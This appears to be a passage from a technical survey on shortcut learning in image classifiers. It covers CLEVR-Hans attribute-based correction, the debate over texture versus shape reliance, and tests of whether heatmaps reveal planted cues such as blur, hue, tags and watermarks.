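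| Penalizing the heatmap | 1.6 percentage points | Share of importance on the object up by as much as 14 points |

Cutouts worked best against the corner square and backgrounds strongly linked to the class. They helped less against the color cast, because the object keeps its tint after the background is removed. The heatmap penalties were more competitive there, but their gains remained small and inconsistent. These figures probably overstate how well all the methods work, since Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's strength by its accuracy on the randomized test. Part of a color cast also lies outside the object, unlike the gray of a cube.

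Dembinsky and colleagues also combined the methods on a ResNet-18 trained with the corner square in its strongest form. The network became more accurate without the shortcut, and its heatmaps moved to the clothing. Yet the maps became worse at predicting which pixels would change the output when replaced. They conclude that the training had changed the explanation more than it changed the network's behavior.

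### Describing objects by named attributes

Stammer and colleagues propose a two-part alternative. The first part, based on Slot Attention, separates the scene into objects and predicts each one's shape, size, color, material and position. They pretrained it on CLEVR scenes labeled with these attributes. The second, a Set Transformer, predicts the class from the resulting table of objects and attributes.

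Integrated gradients then scores the entries of this table instead of the pixels. "Cube" and "gray" are separate entries even when they describe the same object, so a user can mark the first as relevant and the second as irrelevant. The penalty has the same form as before, but $A$ and $e$ now refer to attributes. The results were as follows:

| Data set | Attribute-based model | Validation, with shortcuts | Test, without shortcuts |
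|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Uncorrected | 98.55% | 81.71% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Corrected | 100.00% | 91.31% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Uncorrected | 96.88% | 90.97% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Corrected | 98.76% | 94.96% |

Naming the attributes did not prevent the shortcut. Before the correction, the model correctly classified only 52.98% of the class 1 test images. But the explanation now included the color by name, so the researchers could correct the model's reliance on it.

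The comparison with the standard network is uneven because the attribute-based model had attribute labels from its earlier training. The simulated user also supplied the complete class rules, which contain more information than outlines of the objects. When the second part of the corrected model received the true attributes instead of the predicted ones, the model was almost perfect, so most of its remaining errors came from wrongly predicted attributes.

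Stammer and colleagues also tried a single rule for all images, that gray must never matter. It penalizes the model for being sensitive to the gray entries:

$$\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{id}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{id}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{ik}\Bigr)^2$$

Here $z_{id}$ is an entry in the attribute table, $A_{id}$ is 1 for the gray entries and 0 for all others, and $\hat y_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 52.98% to 83.50%, but accuracy over all classes rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%. Because the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The results varied a lot between runs, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

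An attribute's name can also be misleading. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving model that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. It can mistake one for the other and still stop correctly, but its explanation is then wrong. Labels for the attributes prevent this, and models tested on CLEVR-Hans usually have them, so good results there are weak evidence about tasks without such labels.

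*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) describes a model that finds attributes without labels by grouping similar objects. A person then looks at examples and names the groups. For the class with the large gray cube, the explanation consisted of five groups: four contained gray objects, one of which also included red objects, and the fifth contained large objects. None corresponded to "cube", so the person summarized the rule as "a large gray object". Setting the gray groups to zero reduced the effect of the shortcut more than penalizing the explanation did.

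### Tests with newer models

Turan and colleagues recently repeated the CLEVR-Hans test with another attribute-based system. One network selected a few attributes, a second classified the scene from these alone, and a third selected misleading attributes to make the classifier more robust. On CLEVR-Hans3, the system scored 99.44% with the shortcuts and 94.21% without them. The score without shortcuts rose to 97.11% when 1% of the training and validation images had no shortcut, and to 98.88% when 5% had none. A small number of cubes in other colors can thus correct much of the reliance on the shortcut. A version that selected pixels instead of attributes often produced masks covering whole objects or irrelevant background.

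Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can state a rule in words. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Abductive Logical Rule Induction*, tested one called Qwen-7B on CLEVR-Hans. Asked directly, it scored 54.76% in validation and 51.60% in the test. It had hardly learned the task, so this small gap doesn't show that it avoided the shortcut. When a logic program derived the rule from the model's descriptions, the scores were 88.37% and 81.85%. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) reports that color also affects such models outside artificial scenes, since recoloring biomedical images changes their answers.

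In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) combined vision-language models with a search for short logical rules that fit 20 example images. With Qwen3-VL, some of the rules for CLEVR-Hans3 wrongly relied on the colors "red" and "gold". These colors are not the planted shortcuts, so they probably came from chance patterns in the few examples. Because the rules named the colors, the researchers could delete them from the list of allowed properties, which improved accuracy by 13.3%.

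## Texture and shape reliance measured by altering images

A digit or a cube can easily be recolored without changing its shape, but replacing a cat's fur is harder because the cat's contours have to remain visible. Geirhos and colleagues did this with an image-editing algorithm and found that networks usually named the class of the new texture. Many researchers concluded that networks recognize objects mainly by texture. Burgert and colleagues later challenged this conclusion by weakening one cue at a time, and replies published in 2026 have not settled the dispute.

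### The cue-conflict test

The algorithm, style transfer, starts with two pictures, for example a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin. It then adjusts a third picture until a network's feature maps for it resemble those of the cat in one respect and those of the skin in another. In simplified form, it minimizes

$$L = a\sum_{k,p}\bigl(A^k_p - A^k_p(\text{cat})\bigr)^2 + b\sum_{k,l}\bigl(G_{kl} - G_{kl}(\text{skin})\bigr)^2, \qquad G_{kl} = \sum_p A^k_p A^l_p$$

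Here $A^k_p$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $p$, and the constants $a$ and $b$ weight the two terms. The first term preserves the cat's contours by keeping features where they are in its photograph. The second matches the texture statistics of the skin, using the same kind of position-free sums used for the texturized images for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also used 48 pictures of textures, three per category. All four networks tested classified these originals correctly. The researchers combined the objects and textures into 1,280 images and excluded the 80 whose shape and texture belonged to the same category from the analysis.

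Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favored neither shape nor texture. If $n_s$ answers name the category of the shape and $n_t$ name the category of the texture, the share of shape answers is

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

| Observer | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
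| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and none of its top three answers was a cat. The percentages in the table exclude answers that named neither category, which were common because both people and networks had trouble recognizing a substantial fraction of the images.

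Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings. Its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. The preference for texture therefore depends on the training images and isn't built into this type of network. The researchers suggest that networks trained on ordinary photographs may use texture as a shortcut, since training does little to make them learn anything else if texture is enough.

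These results also changed how people interpreted heatmaps and other visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues note that these visualizations often highlighted object parts, which had supported the older view that networks recognize shapes. But a ResNet-50 that classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant may well rely on fur to classify an ordinary photograph of a cat, even when the heatmap covers the whole cat.

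The test is still in use. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* applies a version of it to smaller images and reports that standard networks rely mostly on texture, while networks trained with guidance from a language model shift toward shape.

### Three objections to the test

Burgert and colleagues first object that the texture in these images also carries color and local shape. The sums in $G$ include every feature the network computes, so they capture colors and small contours along with surface patterns. A network that classifies an image by its "bottle texture", a picture of many bottles, may be responding to the shape of a bottle's neck.

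The second objection is that the elephant skin texture also fills the background, which favors texture in a network that pools local evidence. It fills the background because $G$ adds up features over the whole picture and does not confine the texture to the cat.

In the example with 100 patches, 30 of them on the cat, suppose that each patch of elephant skin scores 10 for "elephant" and that the cat's shape adds 5 to the class score for "cat". If the skin fills the image, the average score for "elephant" is 10 and the network classifies the image as "elephant". If the skin covers only the cat, the average is 3 and the network classifies the image as "cat". The network's measured preference reverses even though its sensitivity to each cue stays the same.

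Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, had already tested this by fading the background of the cue-conflict images to white. They used groups of three images: a reference image, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. They counted a trial as a shape match if the network's internal features for the reference image were closer to those for the same-shape image than to those for the same-texture image. Random guessing would produce a shape match 50% of the time.

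A ResNet-50 chose shape in about 2% of cases with the textured background and slightly more than half with a white background. Vision transformers, including CLIP, reached 70% to 80%. The researchers found a very similar pattern when they repeated the test with the original method, in which networks name a category.

Part of this increase may come from the setup, because the matching shapes lay in the same position. Even a ResNet-50 with random weights strongly favored shape. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, all the networks still favored shape over texture. The bias was weaker for unfamiliar shapes and textures, and at the largest sizes some networks favored texture. The background therefore explains much of ResNet-50's extreme result, but ResNet-50 still doesn't reliably go by shape without it.

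Geirhos and colleagues had run a similar control by filling black silhouettes with texture and leaving the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker there too. The team considered these images harder to interpret because the shape and texture cues are less clearly separated.

The third objection is that the icons the human participants clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape when they noticed both shape and texture. In another control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and name the texture, and many answers still followed the shape. This suggests that people find shape hard to ignore, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the icons, since the icon for a texture's category was also an outline.

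### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance instead of preference. They altered one cue at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, using a 3-by-3 patch shuffle for global shape, a 6-by-6 shuffle for local shape, a bilateral filter for texture and greyscale for color.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of a given photograph, for a fifth of a second, and then chose from an alphabetical list of category names or clicked "not clear". The networks classified the same images, and an answer counted only if the network gave the category a probability above 50%. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained:

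| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

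The standard ResNet-50 lost far more from the 6-by-6 shuffle than from smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks of this type are not inherently biased toward texture and that the older ones depend mainly on local shape. Modern training raised the same network's result on the finer shuffle from 28% to 62%, so the architecture alone doesn't determine this dependence. Modern training did not have this effect on EfficientNet. CLIP, which learned from images with captions, came closest to people.

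The ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the outline was in nine rearranged pieces, so these results don't show that it recognizes a cat by its outline. The two groups thus largely agree that ordinary convolutional networks can do without global shape, but they disagree about what such networks use inside a small patch. Geirhos and colleagues emphasize texture, while Burgert and colleagues emphasize contours and parts.

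The size of the texture effect also depends on the choice of photographs. Burgert and colleagues picked the images that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and the network had to distinguish only 16 broad categories. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes separately, smoothing the texture left an average of 62% of the accuracy, and the 6-by-6 shuffle left 24%. Texture therefore matters more when the classes are similar, such as breeds of dog, or when the photographs are less clear. Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. Classes that relied unusually little on local shape included zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall.

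### How cleanly the alterations isolate a cue

Patch shuffling adds straight edges to an image, and these could explain the lost accuracy. To check, Burgert and colleagues copied the edges from a shuffled image onto the original, which left the cat whole under a grid of lines.

| Network | Grid | Accuracy kept with lines only | Accuracy kept after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4 by 4 | 81% | 55% |
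| ResNet-50, standard training | 8 by 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4 by 4 | 96% | 86% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 by 8 | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling always did more damage than the lines alone, but for the standard ResNet-50, the lines alone caused between two-fifths and half of the loss. The 28% in the main test, which used a 6-by-6 grid, therefore probably overstates the network's reliance on local shape. The lines also interrupt some contours, so this control doesn't completely separate the two effects.

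Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that no filter completely removes one cue and leaves the others intact. Some of the networks were trained on images with missing or mixed pieces, which may have prepared them for the shuffled test images. This could explain part of the advantage of modern training.

In another experiment, the researchers suppressed two cues at once. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and failed almost completely when only color remained. This agrees with the main result, but the experiment uses the same filters and so shares their weaknesses.

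A more basic problem is that the alterations may differ in strength. By the researchers' own measures, the bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues could lose more accuracy from the shuffle because the shuffle removes more of the shape than the filter removes of the texture.

### Replies from 2026

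Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this difference in strength. They measured how much an alteration blurs the distinctions between categories, whatever cue it targets. To do so, they described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and compared how far apart the categories lie with how spread out the images are within each category:

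$$J = \frac{\sum_k n_k\,\|\mu_k - \mu\|^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \|z_i - \mu_k\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

Here, $z_i$ describes image $i$, $\mu_k$ is the average of the $n_k$ images in category $k$, and $\mu$ is the average of all images. If $J$ is 4 for the original images and 1 for the altered ones, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0.75, so the alteration removed three-quarters of the separation.

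Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly instead of cutting it up. They varied the strength of both and compared results at similar values of the SDI. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

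Matching the strengths explains only part of the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both alterations. Before matching, at one fixed setting, their ResNet-50 already kept less accuracy under blur (64%) than under distortion (72%). Four of the five networks showed this order then, and only EfficientNet's order changed after matching.

The new alterations also have side effects. Gaussian blur weakens contours as well as texture, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from shape. Distortion can bend an eye but leave it recognizable, whereas a 6-by-6 shuffle would cut it in two, so a network that depends on small parts might do well under distortion and badly after shuffling. The index also relies on hand-designed features, so two alterations that score as equally damaging may not be equally damaging to a trained network. Jiang and colleagues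 acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the chosen alterations, networks, images and features.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticize the cue-conflict images and how researchers score them. They asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures in these images. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. If people can't tell which texture an image contains, their preference for shape is weak evidence of how they weigh two clear cues.

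The score is also a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognizes shape or texture overall. A network that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape share as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. A network's shape share can also rise just because it gets worse at recognizing texture.

The measured reliance on shape also depends on which answers are permitted. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", it gets credit for recognizing a cat when "rabbit" isn't on the list. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21% when all classes were allowed. With a restricted list, these figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape's share of the shape and texture answers would rise from 16% to 40%, although the networks and images are the same.

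Kim and colleagues propose a replacement that tests each cue separately. It uses 6,000 images from ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The score depends on how high the correct answer ranks among all the classes. Convolutional networks rank the correct answer first for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. These figures give an absolute score for each cue, but they don't show that the networks prefer texture, because they come from different objects.

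Doshi and colleagues used visual anagrams, images that contain the same pieces in different arrangements, to give networks an absolute score for global shape. Training on repainted images and adversarial training each greatly increased networks' shape share in the cue-conflict test but had little or no effect on their anagram scores. Across 86 networks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The ResNet-50 that gave 81% shape answers after training on repainted images may therefore have become better at using contours within patches, or less responsive to texture, without learning to recognize a whole cat from the arrangement of its parts.

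### Why heatmaps could not settle the dispute

The disagreement is about cues that share the same pixels, such as the round contour of a cat's eye and the fur around it. The table shows what to expect from three idealized networks, each of which uses a single cue:

| Cue | Heatmap | Accuracy after smoothing | After a 3-by-3 shuffle | After a 6-by-6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | On the cat | Falls | Stays | Stays |
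| Eyes, ears and other small parts | On the cat | Mostly stays | Mostly stays | Falls |
| Whole outline | On the cat | Stays | Falls | Falls |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80%, 83% and 28% of its accuracy in these three tests, so its results are closest to those of the network that uses small parts. Its heatmaps could not have shown this, because they would highlight the cat in every row.

Even if one map covers the whole coat and another only the face, the difference doesn't show whether a model uses texture or local shape, because fur can be most distinctive on the face and small parts are scattered over the whole body. The narrow Grad-CAM maps that Mishra and colleagues took as a sign of texture use fit the local-shape explanation equally well. The results of Jiang and colleagues suggest that altered images haven't fully settled the question either, but a better filter or a fairer comparison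 can at least provide new evidence.

### Color and texture in medical and satellite images

The cue-conflict test works only for objects with a recognizable shape. Burgert and colleagues began their project to compare networks trained on everyday photographs with networks trained on satellite images, according to *Rethinking how models "see"* from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where three of them work. Putting the texture of a forest on the shape of a farm would be hard because neither has a typical outline, but a filter can remove color or texture from any image.

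Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five data sets from each of three fields. The number of classes varied, and a network that guesses does better when there are fewer. They therefore rescaled accuracy so that 0 stands for guessing and 1 for the accuracy on unaltered images:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

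For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 70% in a task with two equally common classes, the network has kept half of its advantage over guessing, since (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5.

On everyday photographs, disrupting shape reduced accuracy the most. Removing color substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical imaging data sets, except chest X-rays, which have no color. Smoothing the texture reduced accuracy moderately on microscope images of tissue and blood cells, but had little effect on photographs of the retina and of skin lesions. The networks relied on texture most for satellite and aerial images, where they also lost accuracy without color.

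Some of these differences depend on training as well as field. When the networks for aerial images started from ImageNet weights, smoothing and color removal did up to 20% less damage, and disrupting shape did up to 7% more. Some of the medical networks were also inaccurate. The one for retinal images classified only 57.5% correctly, so it may have used different cues from those a good network would need.

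Reliance on color or texture is often legitimate in these fields. Diagnosing a skin lesion or a tissue sample can require judging its color. In an aerial image, farmland and residential areas are largely defined by repeated patterns, such as rows of crops or houses, and a farm field can have a boundary of any shape. Color also helps identify what covers the ground. A network that ignored these cues would lose information that human experts use. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning from earlier work on skin lesions that pushing networks toward shape may be counterproductive there.

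A suppression test measures how much a network needs a cue, but it can't show whether the cue is a shortcut, which depends on whether the cue still predicts the label under new conditions. For example, the color of a tissue sample may reflect a disease or the way one laboratory stains its samples. In both cases, the network could lose the same amount of accuracy on greyscale images, and its heatmap could mark the same tissue. Testing the network on samples from other laboratories would help distinguish the two cases.

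## Tests with planted blur, hue and brightness cues

Researchers can test whether a heatmap reveals the cue a network uses only if they already know the cue, which they don't with ordinary photographs. They therefore plant a cue by changing the training images in a way that predicts the label, then check whether the heatmaps reveal it. Birchfield's white square was a planted cue in a corner, where it was easy to find. Blur, hue and brightness are harder to find because they have no distinct shape and can cover any part of an image, including the object.

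### Bird photographs with random labels

A network may ignore a planted cue if the rest of the image is informative enough. *AttributionLab* (2023) raises this objection to tests of this kind. Zhou and colleagues had dealt with much of it by making everything else in the image useless for predicting the label. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Choose two bird species that networks easily confuse, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, with 1,000 training photographs of each.
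2. Keep each photograph's label with probability $r$ and switch it otherwise. In the main experiment $r$ was 0.5, so the label was a coin toss.
3. Alter every photograph that now has the positive label, and leave the others as they are.
4. Train a ResNet-34 from random weights, and keep it for the analysis only if its test accuracy exceeds 95%.

A network that doesn't use the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, here 50%. On 200 test images, its chance of reaching 95% by luck is less than 1 in $10^{43}$. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, and the 70 that passed must have relied almost entirely on the planted cue.

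There were five kinds of alteration:

| Alteration | Region it can affect |
|---|---|
| Blur | Everything outside a circle |
| Dimming | The inside of a circle, most strongly at its center |
| Hue shift | A vertical stripe |
| Random noise | A vertical stripe |
| Watermark with text | A rectangle, in which its position varies |

Zhou and colleagues measured what share of a heatmap's total lies inside the altered region $R$:

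$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

$s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, and the sum in the denominator covers the whole image. $R$ contains every pixel that an alteration can change in either class, because a network can also use the absence of a cue. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, an empty top edge is as informative as a mark at the bottom, so a map that highlights the empty edge is correct.

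A good heatmap should put close to 100% of its total score inside the region, whatever the region's size. None of the five methods tested did this consistently. They were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which hides superpixels in many combinations and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of the score inside regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A map of random scores would put about 40% there. SHAP thus gave a pixel inside the region about 3.3 times the score of a pixel outside it, but nearly a third of the total still fell on pixels that by themselves carried no information about the label.

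Some of that third may be correct. To judge whether someone has dimmed the center of a photograph, a network may compare its brightness with that of the surroundings. But this would not explain why the results depended so much on the type of alteration.

SHAP worked best for the watermark. As a network's accuracy rose during training, the share of attribution that SHAP gave the watermark rose fairly steadily, and it was higher for watermarks in larger type. Zhou and colleagues found weak or noisy trends for the other combinations of method and alteration. Even watermarks were easier to detect when present than when absent, so a map could mislead people about why a network gave a negative answer.

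They also varied $r$ to make the birds themselves partly informative. Suppose $r$ is 0.7 and the network is always right. The altered region alone then allows an accuracy of 100%, the rest of the image alone at most 70%, and neither 50%. By the Shapley rule, the region adds 50 percentage points if it comes first and at least 30 if it comes second, an average of at least 40. That is at least 80% of the 50 points to be divided. In general, for a network that is always right, the region's share should be at least

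$$1.5 - r$$

As $r$ increased, SHAP's share for the watermark clearly fell, which is consistent with this rule. Its shares for blur, dimming, hue and noise showed no such trend, although SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values. SHAP and the rule need not match exactly, because the rule divides accuracy over the whole data set, while SHAP divides the output for one image.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that before relying on a heatmap, developers train a network that is certain to use a known feature, then check whether their chosen method highlights it. For a hue cue, this would show whether the method can find the right stripe. It wouldn't show that a viewer could identify the cue as hue, because a highlighted stripe looks much the same whether the network responds to a hue shift or to noise.

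### When the altered region is the whole image or the whole object

Zhou and colleagues note that the measure depends on the region's size. If the alteration affects every pixel, the two sums in the formula are equal and every heatmap, even a random one, has a share of 100%, so the measure gives no information about the method.

The photograph with 100 patches, 30 of them on the cat, shows how this applies to a cue that fills the object. Suppose the planted cue is a slight shift in the hue of the coat. The table compares it with a mark that fills four patches in a corner and with a tint over the whole image:

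| Heatmap | Share in the corner region | Share on the cat | Share in the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores everywhere | 4% | 30% | 100% |
| Scores only on the cat | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Scores only in the corner | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only a map that highlights the corner does well when the cue is a corner mark, but when the cue is in the cat's coat, any map confined to the cat has a perfect share. Such a map could come from a network that recognizes the outline, or from a program that finds cats without using the network. The measure can still detect evidence in the background, but it can't separate the coat's hue from its pattern or outline. Subtracting the 30% that a uniform map receives doesn't help, because it lowers the share for all these maps equally.

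With random labels, researchers would still know that an accurate network uses the hue, but from how they built the data rather than from the heatmap.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same difficulty for cues that overlap across an image, such as background texture and a color cast. In Clark and colleagues' lightness study, even separate brightness scores reflected the image more than they reflected what the network had learned.

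Images with several biased properties on one object allow a more direct test. For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues generated pictures of two abstract animals that differed in the position of their legs. Each animal was made of eight blocks, whose color and shape were also linked to the class. The researchers put both biases on the animal's body because overlapping properties are especially challenging for heatmaps.

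They didn't test any heatmaps on these images. To find out what their network used, they changed one property at a time and left the rest of the picture alone:

| Property changed | Answers that switched | Variation in the score change explained by the property |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 93.3% |
| Color of the animal | 7.1% | 75.1% |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Color of the background | 2.6% | 0.6% |

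The background changed some answers, but not in a consistent direction. The animal's color had a more consistent effect than the shape of its blocks, although both occupy the same pixels.

### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

Zhou and colleagues knew which region to check. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each data set, they linked one class to a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children before puberty.

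To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to new images. Let $j$ be the class linked to the cue and $\hat y(x)$ the network's answer for image $x$. The reliance score is

$$P\bigl(\hat y(x + \text{cue}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

If a network assigns 200 X-rays to other classes and adding the tag switches 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as reliant if its score exceeded 0.85. Their control networks scored below 0.1 for all three cues and all classes. This check is a controlled transformation, and it establishes reliance without a heatmap.

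They then compared heatmaps with an ideal map that highlights only the cue, using SSIM, an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range over four methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

| Images | Tag, reliant network | Tag, control network | Background blur, reliant network |
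|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

The methods located the tag moderately or very well but largely missed the blur. They also highlighted the tag for networks that did not rely on it. With the gradient method on dog photographs, the control network's maps were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the reliant network's (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test whether the network uses the tag, but does not prove that it does.

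The blur figures come from the paper's appendix, where another table gives different values, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same measure on the hand X-rays. The appendix has no explanation for the difference. The main text follows the lower figures, and their agreement across three data sets supports them, but the exact size of the failure is uncertain.

The similarity index is also open to criticism. In a simple simulation from *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), heatmaps of pure noise had a similarity of 0.965 to the ideal map, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found values near zero for pairs of random images. The index evidently depends on details of the setup, so the contrast between tag and blur within one study is more informative than any single value.

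The researchers blurred the background in this experiment, so the results concern a diffuse cue, not one confined to the object. This cue still has an ideal map, which covers the background and leaves out the dog. If they had blurred the dog instead, any map of the dog would have matched the ideal one, as with the cat's coat.

Adebayo and colleagues also tried concept activation vectors, which measure how strongly a class depends on a property that the user specifies with example images. When the researchers tested for each shortcut directly, this method detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but had trouble with the blur. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and other parts of the hand, the results for reliant and control networks were too similar to reveal any of the shortcuts.

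### Traces that a program can detect

Cardozo and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about the information in heatmaps. They trained 200 networks on simple pictures of shapes, 100 with a planted cue and 100 without one. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single heatmap whether its network had been trained with the cue. They tested the classifier on heatmaps from networks not used in its training, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

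The classifier was right for 79.9% of the heatmaps when the cue was a square in the corner, 83.1% when it was a stripe and 71.7% when it was noise on every pixel. The noise covered the whole image, so the network's reliance on it had apparently changed the maps in some way other than highlighting one area. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't see such traces.

This result shows that a whole-image cue can leave information in a heatmap, but using that information required many networks with a known cue, which someone inspecting a single network for an unknown shortcut does not have. The networks without the cue were also trained only on clean images, so the classifier may have detected the effects of training on noisy images rather than reliance on the noise. Networks trained with equally common noise in every class would have been a better control.

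### How people rated the networks

In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues examined whether explanations change people's decisions. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. The median ratings were:

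| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Reliant network, uninformed | Reliant network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None, only the network's answers | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Heatmaps lowered the median rating of the reliant network from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so they helped somewhat but did not lead participants to reject the network. The median fell below 3 only when participants knew about possible shortcuts and had concept scores. Without an explanation, even informed participants gave the network a 4.

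This kind of rating depends on both whether people notice a shortcut and whether they mind it. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people considered a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some participants who gave a 3 may therefore have noticed the shortcut and found it acceptable. The medians also don't show how much the ratings varied within each group.

### Scoring a heatmap by its overlap with the expected object

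Most evaluations of heatmaps don't plant anything. They measure how well the map overlaps with the object that a person expects the network to use. The pointing game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the object. Another measure gives the share of the total score that falls there, using the same formula as Zhou and colleagues but with a region that a person chose. A third is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the set $H$ of highlighted pixels with the set $O$ of pixels on the object:

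$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap O|}{|H \cup O|}$$

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, explain the problem with an image of a baseball bat. A network might recognize the bat from the player and the glove. An accurate heatmap would then highlight them and have zero overlap with the bat, while a map that wrongly highlighted the bat would score perfectly. Using this measure means assuming that the network works as expected, which is what the heatmap was supposed to check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same criticism, but the practice persists. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods, presents a higher share inside the object's box as a sign of higher fidelity.

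Even a perfect overlap score would not show which of the object's properties the network uses.

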